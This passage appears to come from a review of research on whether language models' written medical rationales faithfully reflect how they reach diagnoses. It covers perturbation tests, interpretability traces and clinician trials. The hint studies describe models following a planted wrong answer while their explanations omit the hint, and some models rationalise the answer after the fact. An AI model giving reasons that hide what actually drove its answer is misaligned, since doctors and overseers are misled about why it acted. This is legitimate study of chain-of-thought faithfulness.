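The score is 3/5, or 0.60, and the paper calls the two unused concepts post-hoc rationalisations. A good doctor might have cited both the facial features and the lithium. The heart defect suggests DiGeorge syndrome even without the facial features. Lithium in early pregnancy raises the risk of a different heart defect, an abnormal tricuspid valve, which one of the wrong options describes. A doctor could mention the lithium to reject that option, but she would give the same answer without knowing about it.

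Two of the three "causal" concepts are also doubtful. DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid function are conclusions, and neither is among the findings in the published case summary. Unless the researchers altered the answer options, they had nothing to delete, and the answer may have changed for some other reason. Of the three concepts that do describe the case, only the heart defect changed the answer when deleted.

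Answers can change quite often for other reasons. Bolla and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times without changing its clinical content. The table compares how often each model changed its answer after the two kinds of edit.

| Model | After removing a cited concept | After rewording only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 33% | 14% |
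| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 51% |

Rewording changed 22.5% of answers on average, compared with 25% for removing a cited concept (the average of the six removal figures; the paper's overall figure is 23.3%). For three of the models, rewording had at least as much effect as removal. Their scores may therefore measure how easily any change in the text changes an answer, a repeatability problem like the one Shyr and colleagues studied with the five Stanford prompts. The concepts themselves had a clearer effect on the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma.

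This instability could also explain why removing a cited concept changed 39.8% of answers when the original was wrong but only 21.2% when it was right. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so any disturbance is more likely to change the answer. The score was also higher for questions on which a model gave varying answers over ten identical runs, as expected if uncertainty were the cause. Bolla and colleagues instead suggest that models can reach right answers through shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Researchers could test between the two explanations by removing an equally long passage that the model had not cited and comparing the results.

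### Changing a detail and reading the new rationale

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical questions and examined both the new answer and the new rationale. They tested 14 models on four sets of questions and collected about 364,000 responses. One group of edits changed a patient's age or sex, reversed a statement such as "reports fever", or replaced a description such as "mild" with "severe".

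In one test, researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, the headache and nausea that people can get soon after climbing to high altitude. The model correctly chose acetazolamide over dexamethasone, digoxin and diltiazem. The researchers then changed "acute" to "chronic". Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, which develops in people who live at high altitude for years. But the model began its new rationale by describing mountain sickness as "also known as acute mountain sickness", discussed the treatment of the acute disease and chose acetazolamide again.

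Xu and colleagues sort every such result by two questions: whether the new rationale mentions the new detail, and whether the answer changes. The chain-decoupling rate is the share of edits for which neither happens:

chain-decoupling rate = edits with no mention and no change of answer / all edits

The table covers 10,615 edits across 11 open models.

| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
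|---|---|---|
| Rationale mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Rationale does not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The chain-decoupling rate is therefore 72.9%. This figure excludes GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, because the researchers had saved those models' answers but not their rationales. Among the open models, the rate ranged from 25.6% for Meditron-7B to 95.9% for BioMistral-7B, whose rationales of about 21 words had little room for detail.

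A program checked whether each rationale mentioned the change by searching for the new word or, where the edit had reversed a statement, for any negative phrase. This method could miss a paraphrase such as "a longer course of illness" for "chronic", so Xu and colleagues had a language model judge all the rationales by meaning. The rate was 74.3%, so word matching does not explain the high figure.

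The objection about redundant evidence still applies. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and agreed that the original answer had not clearly become wrong in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually acceptable. However, that figure includes questions that a clinician found ambiguous. Both clinicians saw no shift at all in only 60.4% of the questions, and one judged 26.9% invalid. In about a quarter of the sample, the only edit was an added irrelevant sentence, which should not change the answer.

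Xu and colleagues reply that a faithful rationale should still mention the new detail, even if the answer stays the same. That is reasonable for "chronic", which changes the disease in question, but less so for a patient's age when age has no bearing on the diagnosis, since a concise doctor would leave it out. A fair comparison would need to report how often the original rationales mentioned the original detail. If they rarely mentioned age either, its absence from the new rationales is weak evidence that they are unfaithful.

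The name "decoupling" is also misleading about which link failed. In the mountain sickness case, the rationale supports acetazolamide, which is the answer the model gave. The written steps may well have produced that answer, but they did not describe the question the model had received.

The 16.6% of edits in the last cell of the table are stronger evidence of unfaithful rationales, because the answer changed but the rationale did not mention the new detail. The models always chose the most probable next token, so an unchanged question should have produced the same answer, and the edit must have caused the change. Redundant evidence cannot explain a changed answer. A doctor reading one of these rationales would not have learned which detail changed the diagnosis. These cases make up about 85% of all changed answers (16.6 out of 19.5), and the share is still about 85% without Meditron-7B,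 which changed its answers unusually often.

### Editing the rationale

Removing evidence from the question can't show whether the written steps affect the answer. For that, researchers have to alter the steps. *CASE* (2026), a study of how to make chains of thought more faithful, gives plain definitions of two of Lanham and colleagues' tests. In the filler-token test, the researcher replaces the whole chain with "…" and records how often the answer changes over M questions:

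filler-token score = (1/M) × Σ 1(new answer ≠ original answer)

In the early-answering test, the researcher shows the model only the first sentence of its written reasoning, then the first two, and so on, and asks for an answer each time. If the model answers "fat embolism" before the reasoning has compared any diseases, the comparison probably did not determine its answer.

Xu and colleagues ran related tests on all 14 models. They removed the final answer from a rationale, then cut the text short, deleted a step, changed a number, inserted an irrelevant sentence or swapped two steps, and let the model continue. The median change in accuracy was about zero. The accuracy of GPT-4o, the model in the group most closely related to GPT-4, fell 0.3 percentage points from 85%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the rationales are largely "decorative", meaning that the text does not determine the answer.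 They call a rationale unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what did determine the answer.

But a model's accuracy can stay stable while its answers change, because it can lose some right answers and gain others. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose by less than two points, but it changed its answer after 30% of the cuts and 22% of the deletions, so its written steps clearly had some influence. The word "decorative" better describes the steps of the larger Qwen2.5-14B, which changed its answer after 17% of the cuts and no more than 5% of the other edits.

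The edits were also mild, and none put a false medical claim into the rationale. The inserted sentences included a reminder about the order of operations in arithmetic, and the altered number could be any number in the text, even a step number. The model could still read the original question and work out the answer again. Replacing "petechiae favour fat embolism" with a confident argument for a clot would be a much harder test of whether the model follows its own reasoning.

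Deleting a step that seems essential may leave the answer unchanged. Barez and colleagues describe a case from Lanham and colleagues' work in which a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted. The model may have reached the answer in several ways at once. A changed answer would also be ambiguous. An edited rationale can be text that the model would never have written, so the change may be due to the unfamiliar text instead of reliance on the missing step.

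In a third test, Xu and colleagues compared chains of thought with direct answers. Across nine open models, the median accuracy was 0.4 points lower with a chain, which they take as a sign that the chains were unnecessary. Yet Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1 points lower when it wrote its reasoning, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 10.7 points lower. Drops that large would be very unlikely if the reasoning had no influence on the answer. Lanham and colleagues had already found that a model's reliance on its chain is not strongly correlated with how much the chain improves its accuracy.

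The team also tried to fix the problem by prompting GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B to make the final answer follow strictly from the written steps, and to revise the reasoning until it did. The measures of how the answers responded to edits barely changed. Diagnostic reasoning prompts are instructions of the same kind, so asking GPT-4 to reason like a doctor does not guarantee that its diagnosis depends on the reasoning it writes.

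### Planting a hint

Afolabi and colleagues added a hint naming a wrong answer, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B", to their 100 questions. When a hint changes the answer, the researcher knows the cause and can check whether the rationale mentions it.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Accuracy with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
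| Chose the hinted wrong answer | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation mentioned the hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |

The models chose the hinted wrong answer in 239 cases, and in about 198 of these the explanation did not mention the hint. Claude followed the hint about as often when it mentioned the hint (80.4%) as when it did not (79.6%). When the hint was correct, all three models scored 99% or 100%, and none of the 300 explanations acknowledged the hint.

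The objection about redundant evidence does not apply to these results, because nothing in the patient's description supported the new answer and the models had usually chosen a different one without the hint. The models then had to give medical reasons for a diagnosis they would otherwise have rejected, much as GPT-4 did when researchers asked it why an imaginary student had chosen malacoplakia.

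The size of the effect is weaker evidence about ordinary use. The hint stated the answer as a fact, and a model that follows its user's instructions may have treated it as the correct answer to explain. A real patient's notes are more likely to contain a tentative suggestion, such as "possible clot" in a referral letter. The prompt also limited the explanation to two to four sentences. The program that searched for acknowledgements looked for phrases containing the word "hint", so it would have missed "as you indicated". Afolabi and colleagues checked some explanations by hand and found no errors, but they describe the acknowledgement rates as lower limits.

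A subtler cue had almost no effect. The researchers gave the models three worked examples in which the right answer was always option B, then a question whose right answer was a different option. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases, and accuracy was slightly higher than without the pattern. These results contrast with the earlier ones for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Newer models may be less sensitive to the position of the answer, or three examples on fairly easy questions may be too weak a cue.

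Xu and colleagues obtained a very different result with GPT-4o-mini when they shuffled the options. Its average accuracy on three sets of questions fell from 77.3% to 38.5%, and it chose the same content in both versions only 39.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If the model's choices depended so little on what the options mean, it is hard to see how it scored 77.3% on the original versions, unless it had memorised the letters. An error in matching letters to the shuffled options would produce the same pattern, and the study describes no check for one, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

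### What readers of the answers noticed

Afolabi and colleagues also asked people to rate the three models' answers to 30 medical questions from a public internet forum. Five physicians, most of them still in training, scored each answer from 1 to 5 for logical consistency, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. Ten lay people scored how easy each answer was to understand and act on, and how trustworthy it seemed.

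| Average rating | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: easy to act on | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay people: easy to understand | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

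The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy and completeness but almost none in logical consistency. Lay people found Gemini's answers the easiest to understand, although physicians rated them the least accurate. Lay people also trusted GPT-5 and Claude about equally (3.98 and 3.91), while physicians considered GPT-5 more accurate. The GPT-5 answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. Raters within each group agreed only moderately (intraclass correlation of about 0.5). A limit on the length of Claude's answers may have lowered its completeness score.

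The paper describes the physicians' scores as ratings of faithfulness, but the scores measure plausibility and medical quality. The prompt asked for a short answer with no unnecessary detail, and the physicians could not learn what had produced that answer. They flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings. Careful reading would not have exposed the planted hints either, because a reader who sees only the explanation has no sign that a hint existed.

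A close match between scores for reasoning and diagnosis also doesn't show that the stated reasons produced the answer. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* found that the two scores never differed by three points or more, and concluded that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis". But a model that recognised a disease by pattern and then wrote a textbook justification would score well on both, and one that recognised the wrong disease and justified it would score badly on both.

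### Taking away the right option

Another way to look for pattern matching is to remove the correct answer from the options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option ("Reassurance", in one question) with "None of the other answers". A clinician reviewed the changed questions, and the researchers kept the 68 in which the new option was clearly correct. Six models answered both versions with a chain-of-thought prompt.

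All six models did worse on the changed version. The two reasoning models lost the least, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26.5 and 36.8 points, but the paper's text and table differ on which model had which drop, so GPT-4o lost either 26.5 or 36.8 points.

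Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. But the changed version requires a model to be confident enough to reject every remaining option, while the original only requires it to find the best one. Licensing questions also often ask for the "most appropriate" step, which encourages test-takers to choose the least bad option. Doctors might lose points too, but none took the test. Llama's 38-point drop still suggests that it often depended on seeing the familiar answer.

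The experiment tested how robust the answers are and did not examine the content of the chains of thought, so it bears only indirectly on whether the explanations are faithful. If a model picks an option because it looks familiar, a rationale that presents the choice as a deduction from the patient's findings leaves out the real reason. GPT-4 could not have used this shortcut in the Stanford study, which gave it no options to recognise. Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests without options suggest that the shortcut matters most for small models, which lost more accuracy than the leading ones.

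### Can a rationale be faithful without mentioning the hint?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is not an explanation of a model's answer unless someone has tested it. In their view, the steps of a faithful chain must affect the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on those steps and not on some hidden factor, and the chain must disclose every critical cause. They are inconsistent about whether the logic must also be sound. They call soundness optional because a model can reason badly, but then include it among the jointly necessary conditions. Soundness should not be required, since a chain that accurately reported bad reasoning would surely be faithful.

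They examined 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from 2024 and 2025 to find out how often researchers skip such tests. GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, and the team added manual checks for medicine and other high-stakes fields. In 21.7% of the papers, and in 14 of the 35 on medicine, a central claim depended on the chain being a true account of how the model worked. The medical sample is small. The Stanford definition of interpretability allows readers to make the same assumption.

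Much of the evidence that chains of thought are unfaithful comes from tests that check whether the chain mentions a hint given in the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a chain can leave out a hint and still be faithful. A network carries out many computations at once, and any readable summary has to omit some of them. They take a missing hint as a sign that the account may be incomplete, not that it is false.

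They tested this with three small open models on non-medical questions that require several steps. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. The researchers picked that answer at random from the options the model had not chosen when it had no hint. Other hints marked the answer with black squares or placed it in the question's metadata. By the usual standard, at least 80% of the reasoning chains that followed a hint were unfaithful because they did not mention it. But when the researchers replaced those chains with "…", the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so the chains had contributed to those answers without mentioning the hint.

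Zaman and Srivastava then asked each question 128 times to see whether the hint would eventually appear. If a single chain mentions it with probability p, the chance that at least one of k chains does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

For Google's Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 chains. They see this as evidence that the model used the hint in its reasoning but often left it out for brevity. The figure is less reassuring for a doctor, who normally reads one rationale, because a 90% chance over 16 attempts requires only a 13% chance on each, if every question is alike. The other two models stayed below 50%, and asking again made little difference for the hints in black squares or attached data. Those results look more like concealment, or at least an influence that the models could not put into words.

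Their strongest evidence comes from a method called causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It may act directly, or it may first change the chain, which then changes the answer. To measure the second route, the researchers gave a model the original question without the hint but with the chain it had written under the hint's influence:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | original question, hinted chain) − P(hinted answer | original question, original chain)

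For the professor hint, this effect was positive for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains did not mention the professor. So the chains were more than justifications added afterwards. The hint's direct effect on the answer was often just as important, and it was generally larger when the hint was in the attached data.

In the case of the woman with the broken hip, a note that the surgeon suspects a clot might lead a model to write about her pulse and oxygen level and leave out her petechiae. That one-sided rationale could then lead it to diagnose a clot. The written reasons would have helped produce the answer, as Zaman and Srivastava argue, but they would also have hidden why the model gave those reasons, which is what Barez and colleagues object to. A doctor unaware of the note's influence might mistake the surgeon's opinion and the model's diagnosis for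 two independent views.

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they maintain that any notable amount of it is dangerous. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains are faithful. Their evidence is also weakened by the language model they used to judge whether a chain mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When they repeated two of their tests using only chains that contained no words from the hint, the conclusions held.

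Both papers recommend combining several tests, including tests of the model's internal activity. Barez and colleagues concede that an unfaithful rationale can help a doctor who checks it, but warn that it could hide systematic errors, for example if the model had copied the diagnosis from a similar case in its training data.

One view is that chains of reasoning matter more in hard tasks, where a model cannot reach the answer without writing out the steps. Lanham and colleagues' results give this some support, since two of the tasks in which models relied most on their chains were ones they could hardly do without them. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed the answer more often on difficult questions, although uncertain answers change more easily anyway. If the same holds for GPT-4, its rationales may have influenced its answers more in the *New England Journal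 of Medicine* cases, which it got right only about a third of the time, than in the examination questions. The Stanford study can't show whether they did, because the team did not edit any rationale and ask the model to continue from it.

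## What can be seen inside the model

Perturbation tests use only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who have the model's weights can also record what it computes in between. At each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to predict the next token. The model has no direct access to these computations, as *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* points out, so its rationale is not an introspective report of them.

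### Who could look inside GPT-4

OpenAI never released GPT-4's weights, so only the company could record the model's activations. Outsiders could send it text and read the replies, but most of that access has now ended. The table combines the dates in *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, with those OpenAI gave in November 2026.

| Model version | Access through the standard interface |
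|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Ended March 26, 2026 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Ended October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Ended October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Ended October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 | Until January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 | Until January 14, 2027 |

*Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), a Brazilian news report, confirms that the October shutdown went ahead. Nobody outside OpenAI can now query the original GPT-4 unless the company has arranged dedicated capacity for it, as it sometimes does for models after their shutdown date.

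Researchers can therefore no longer repeat the Stanford study on its original model in the ordinary way. An exact repeat would have been difficult even earlier, because Savage and colleagues named the model only as "GPT-4" and could have used either of its first two versions when they worked in the spring and summer of 2023. OpenAI's suggested replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol, is a different model, so a new result from it would be weak evidence about the old one. Other researchers can still reanalyse the published responses and grades, but they can't edit a rationale and have GPT-4 continue from it.

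### How a sparse autoencoder works

Raw activations are hard to read. The standard view is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller program that tries to separate the concepts. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains that an ordinary autoencoder usually compresses its input into fewer numbers, while a sparse one spreads it over many more but keeps nearly all of them at or close to zero.

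The process starts with the activations x from one layer at one token. The autoencoder gives each of its features a score, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It then tries to rebuild the original activations from the few features that are left:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here z holds the feature scores and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the numbers in W_enc, W_dec and b to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², without a preset list of concepts to look for.

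In a toy version of the fat embolism case, suppose x is (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder has a feature for petechiae that points along (1, 0), one for recent surgery along (0, 1) and one for fat embolism along (0.6, 0.8). If b is zero and each feature has the same direction for encoding and decoding, the scores are 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. If k is 1, the autoencoder keeps only fat embolism and reconstructs x exactly. Without a fat embolism feature, it would keep recent surgery and reconstruct x as (0, 0.8), with a squared error of 0.36. An autoencoder with too few features can therefore leave out the diagnosis and show only a finding.

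Features come without names, so researchers, or another language model, read the passages in which a feature is most active and write a label. A label that fits those passages can be wrong for other text. For example, Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that a feature with the public label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

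### OpenAI's autoencoder for GPT-4

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens of text. The activations came from a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. Large autoencoders tend to end up with many "dead" features that never become active. These made up to 90% of the features in some of the team's trials, but changes to the training method reduced the share to 7%.

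To measure how much the autoencoder had captured, the team replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the reconstruction. The model's next-token predictions fell to about the level of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. On a more common measure, which compares this drop with the drop from deleting the activations, the reconstruction scored 98.2%. The team preferred the first figure because deleting the activations is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison.

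The researchers also used 61 sets of examples to check whether individual features matched known properties of text, such as its language or whether its tone was positive. GPT-4's features did better than its raw activations, and they improved during training without being trained for these tasks.

Gao and colleagues reported that much of the activity they sampled did not correspond to a single clear concept, especially in GPT-4. They also thought their 64-token passages might be too short to show the model's most interesting behaviour. A diagnosis can depend on details that are further apart than that. In the Stanford example, about 90 words separate the woman's surgery from her petechiae, so no 64-token passage could include both.

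The team published its code, autoencoders for open models, and a viewer for GPT-4's features. Outsiders could browse the features but could not run a patient's case through GPT-4 and see which ones became active. The work showed that GPT-4's activity could be partly broken down into understandable features, but it did not trace how those features led to a diagnosis.

### Tracing a diagnosis in Claude 3.5 Haiku

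Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model the company released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder approximates part of the network's computation with 30 million features, so researchers can estimate how much each feature contributes to later ones. They draw the result as an attribution graph, which maps the steps from the prompt to one output token, and group related features by hand.

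The patient was a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. Claude had to choose one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that involves high blood pressure.

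Features for preeclampsia became active even though the prompt did not contain the word. Their strongest input came from the features for pregnancy, then from those for blood pressure, while the other findings contributed less. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a second candidate diagnosis, were active at the same time. The preeclampsia features activated features for further symptoms of the disease, including the two most likely answers.

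A graph of this kind describes an imitation of Claude, so the team tested it on Claude itself. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features and ran the prompt again, the features for other symptoms of preeclampsia became inactive, and the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. The internal diagnosis had therefore helped determine the answer. Evidence of this kind is missing for GPT-4's rationales.

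After answering, Claude wrote that the case "strongly suggests preeclampsia" and that visual disturbances are a warning sign of severe disease. The table compares these statements with the trace.

| | Trace | Written rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Preeclampsia | Main candidate, and suppressing it changed the answer | Named as the likely diagnosis |
| Pregnancy and blood pressure | Strongest evidence | Not singled out |
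| Gallbladder or bile duct disease | Active as an alternative | Not mentioned |
| Why ask about vision | Linked to preeclampsia | Could signal severe disease |

The rationale named the right disease, so it was faithful on the main point, but it was incomplete because it omitted the model's second candidate. The simplified trace can't show whether severity was the reason for asking about vision. The model wrote the rationale after the answer, so the rationale had no part in producing it.

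Lindsey and colleagues published three more cases, and one was much less clear. A 45-year-old man had a month of tiredness and breathlessness, with ankles that swelled by evening. Claude chose to ask about chest pain and wrote that the reply would significantly change the diagnostic approach. Features for heart failure received input from the swelling and the breathlessness, as a doctor would expect. But features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, also contributed to the choice of chest pain, though they received only weak input from the man's symptoms. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had compared how likely chest pain was in the two diseases, although a doctor would probably have readily accepted its written rationale.

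### Studies of medical models and tasks

Jiang and colleagues found no clinical study that had measured the gap between a model's internal and written reasoning. An experiment by Ahsan and Wallace comes close to doing so. They searched two small open models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2, for the feature that best predicted whether a hospital patient was Black or white. In both models, this was a feature for African American identity that also became active on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

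They then strengthened this feature while the models read 500 hospital summaries and judged whether each patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The models had to state the patient's race on a separate line and usually gave the race the researchers had induced, but none of the reasoning that followed mentioned race.

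The experiment is a little harder to interpret because the feature also responds to violence and prison. Strengthening it may have introduced those ideas directly as well as through race.

Removing the race features reduced bias in a simple task but had little effect in more realistic ones, so finding a feature that influences an answer does not mean that removing it will correct the answer. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and deleting the feature lowered it to 46%. In more realistic tasks, such as deciding on pain relief, deleting race features changed the model's preference between "yes" and "no" by less than 3%, and an instruction in the prompt usually reduced bias more.

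*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty in triage. Physicians had judged 144 of its 400 cases hazardous, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, recognised 65 of these (45%). The researchers also trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to pick out hazardous cases from the model's activations. Given one hazardous and one harmless case, the probe scored the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time.

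The paper goes too far in concluding that the model had near-perfect knowledge that it failed to act on. A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Some of the probe's 98.2% may also reflect writing style rather than danger. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, and the rest were real patients' messages, so a probe that recognised only the source would score about 83%.

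Basu and colleagues tested four methods of correcting the model when it missed hazards. One used a sparse autoencoder, which identified 3,695 features associated with hazards, but raising the activations of the top 20 corrected none of the 79 missed cases. The best method pushed the model's activations towards those typical of recognised hazards. It corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had recognised. The autoencoder's failure is weak evidence against the technique, since it was trained on only 62,662 tokens, compared with 40 billion for GPT-4's autoencoder.

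### What internal evidence could settle about the prompts

Internal evidence could help researchers choose between the Stanford team's explanations for GPT-4's flat accuracy, at least in an open model that behaves similarly. They could give that model the fat embolism case with all five prompts and examine its activity before it writes any reasoning. Finding fat embolism features already active would not by itself prove post-hoc rationalisation, because a doctor may also begin with a hunch and then test it. Researchers would have to intervene, for example by suppressing the features for a clot in the lung while the model writes and reads its list of candidates, to see whether the final diagnosis depends on the comparison.

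The reasoning styles would differ in little more than format if the same features determined the answer with every prompt and changing the model's activity during the written reasoning did not affect the answer. They would be different methods if the differential diagnosis prompt made the model use rival diseases in its computation and the analytic prompt made it use the disease mechanism. With the Bayesian prompt, researchers could check whether a stated probability, such as 5% or 60%, affects the diagnosis.

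This would take far more work than the pregnancy case, where the graph explained a single short answer. A rationale contains many tokens, and each can influence the next. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) offers one way to reduce the work: tracing selected tokens in the written reasoning and building a small graph for each sentence. The method is not specific to medicine.

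One successful trace provides little evidence about how the model diagnoses other patients. Lindsey and colleagues obtained a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Even in those examples, the graphs capture a small fraction of the computation and don't explain the model's attention patterns, which move information between tokens. The medical cases were also textbook cases. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that the preeclampsia trace can justify local trust, meaning trust in this type of diagnosis in this type of case.

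The samples are also small. If researchers traced four randomly chosen cases and the rationale matched the computation in all of them, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as 53% at the usual 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53). They would need 59 matches in a row to show that the rate is below 5%.

Samples of that size have required a lot of labelling by hand, but this may change. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features instead. On questions such as the capital of the state containing a given city, the model found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts, and the team went on to annotate 1,000 graphs automatically. Diagnosis will be harder to check because a patient's case may have several reasonable routes to the same disease, rather than one known intermediate step.

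## Whether explanations help doctors judge the advice

Even an unfaithful rationale is useful if it helps doctors accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Researchers test this by having doctors diagnose cases with and without a model's help. They call it adherence when the doctor's diagnosis matches the model's and overriding when it doesn't. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions.

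Suppose a model wrongly diagnoses a blood clot in the lung in the 80-year-old woman with the broken hip. If a doctor notices that the rationale ignores the petechiae and diagnoses fat embolism instead, the doctor has overridden wrong advice. Writing "blood clot" counts as adherence even if the doctor already held that opinion before seeing the advice, so adherence includes agreement that the advice did not cause.

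### Three kinds of explanation for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared three formats of advice from GPT-4. In late 2025, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses without answer options. The researchers randomly assigned them to a control group without advice or to one of three formats:

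- The standard output gave one diagnosis with little or no explanation, in about 63 words.
- The differential diagnosis listed five diseases in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each, in about 209 words.
- The chain of thought reasoned step by step to one diagnosis, in about 189 words.

The radiologists saw GPT-4's output, including all its errors. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each group was than the control group of 24 radiologists.

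| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over control (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard output | 24 | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to +11.8) | 0.15 |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% (first choice), 80% (all five) | +2.5 (−4.0 to +9.0) | 0.45 |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | +12.2 (+5.3 to +19.2) | 0.001 |

Only the chain-of-thought format produced a significant gain. It also beat the standard output by 7.2 points (p = 0.040) and the differential diagnosis by 9.7 points (p = 0.004). The radiologists rated the three formats about equally helpful, so their ratings did not reflect this difference.

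The differential diagnosis format in the trial did not narrow its list to a single answer, unlike the Stanford prompt of the same name. The trial did not test intuitive, analytic or Bayesian explanations.

### How much of the gain came from the explanation

GPT-4 was right more often with the chain of thought, so radiologists in that group received better advice as well as a different explanation. Of the 20 cases, GPT-4 diagnosed one more correctly with the chain of thought than with the standard output, and three more than with the first choice in the differential diagnosis. If the radiologists had simply copied GPT-4, the chain-of-thought group would have been more accurate than the other two by 5 and 15 percentage points. The actual differences were 7.2 and 9.7 points, so better advice could explain most of the first and all of the second.

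Spitzer and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of explanation format with a statistical model that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The chain-of-thought group still did better than the standard output group (p = 0.016) and the differential diagnosis group (p < 0.001), which supports an effect of the format itself. However, GPT-4 gave only four to seven wrong first-choice diagnoses per format, and not all on the same cases, so some of the apparent effect of format may be due to differences between cases.

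A stricter check used only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in every format or wrong in every format. The published percentages are consistent with a subset of eight cases. Accuracy was highest with the differential diagnosis (95.8%), followed by the chain of thought (94.0%), the standard output (89.6%) and the control group (77.6%). The chain of thought no longer had a significant effect.

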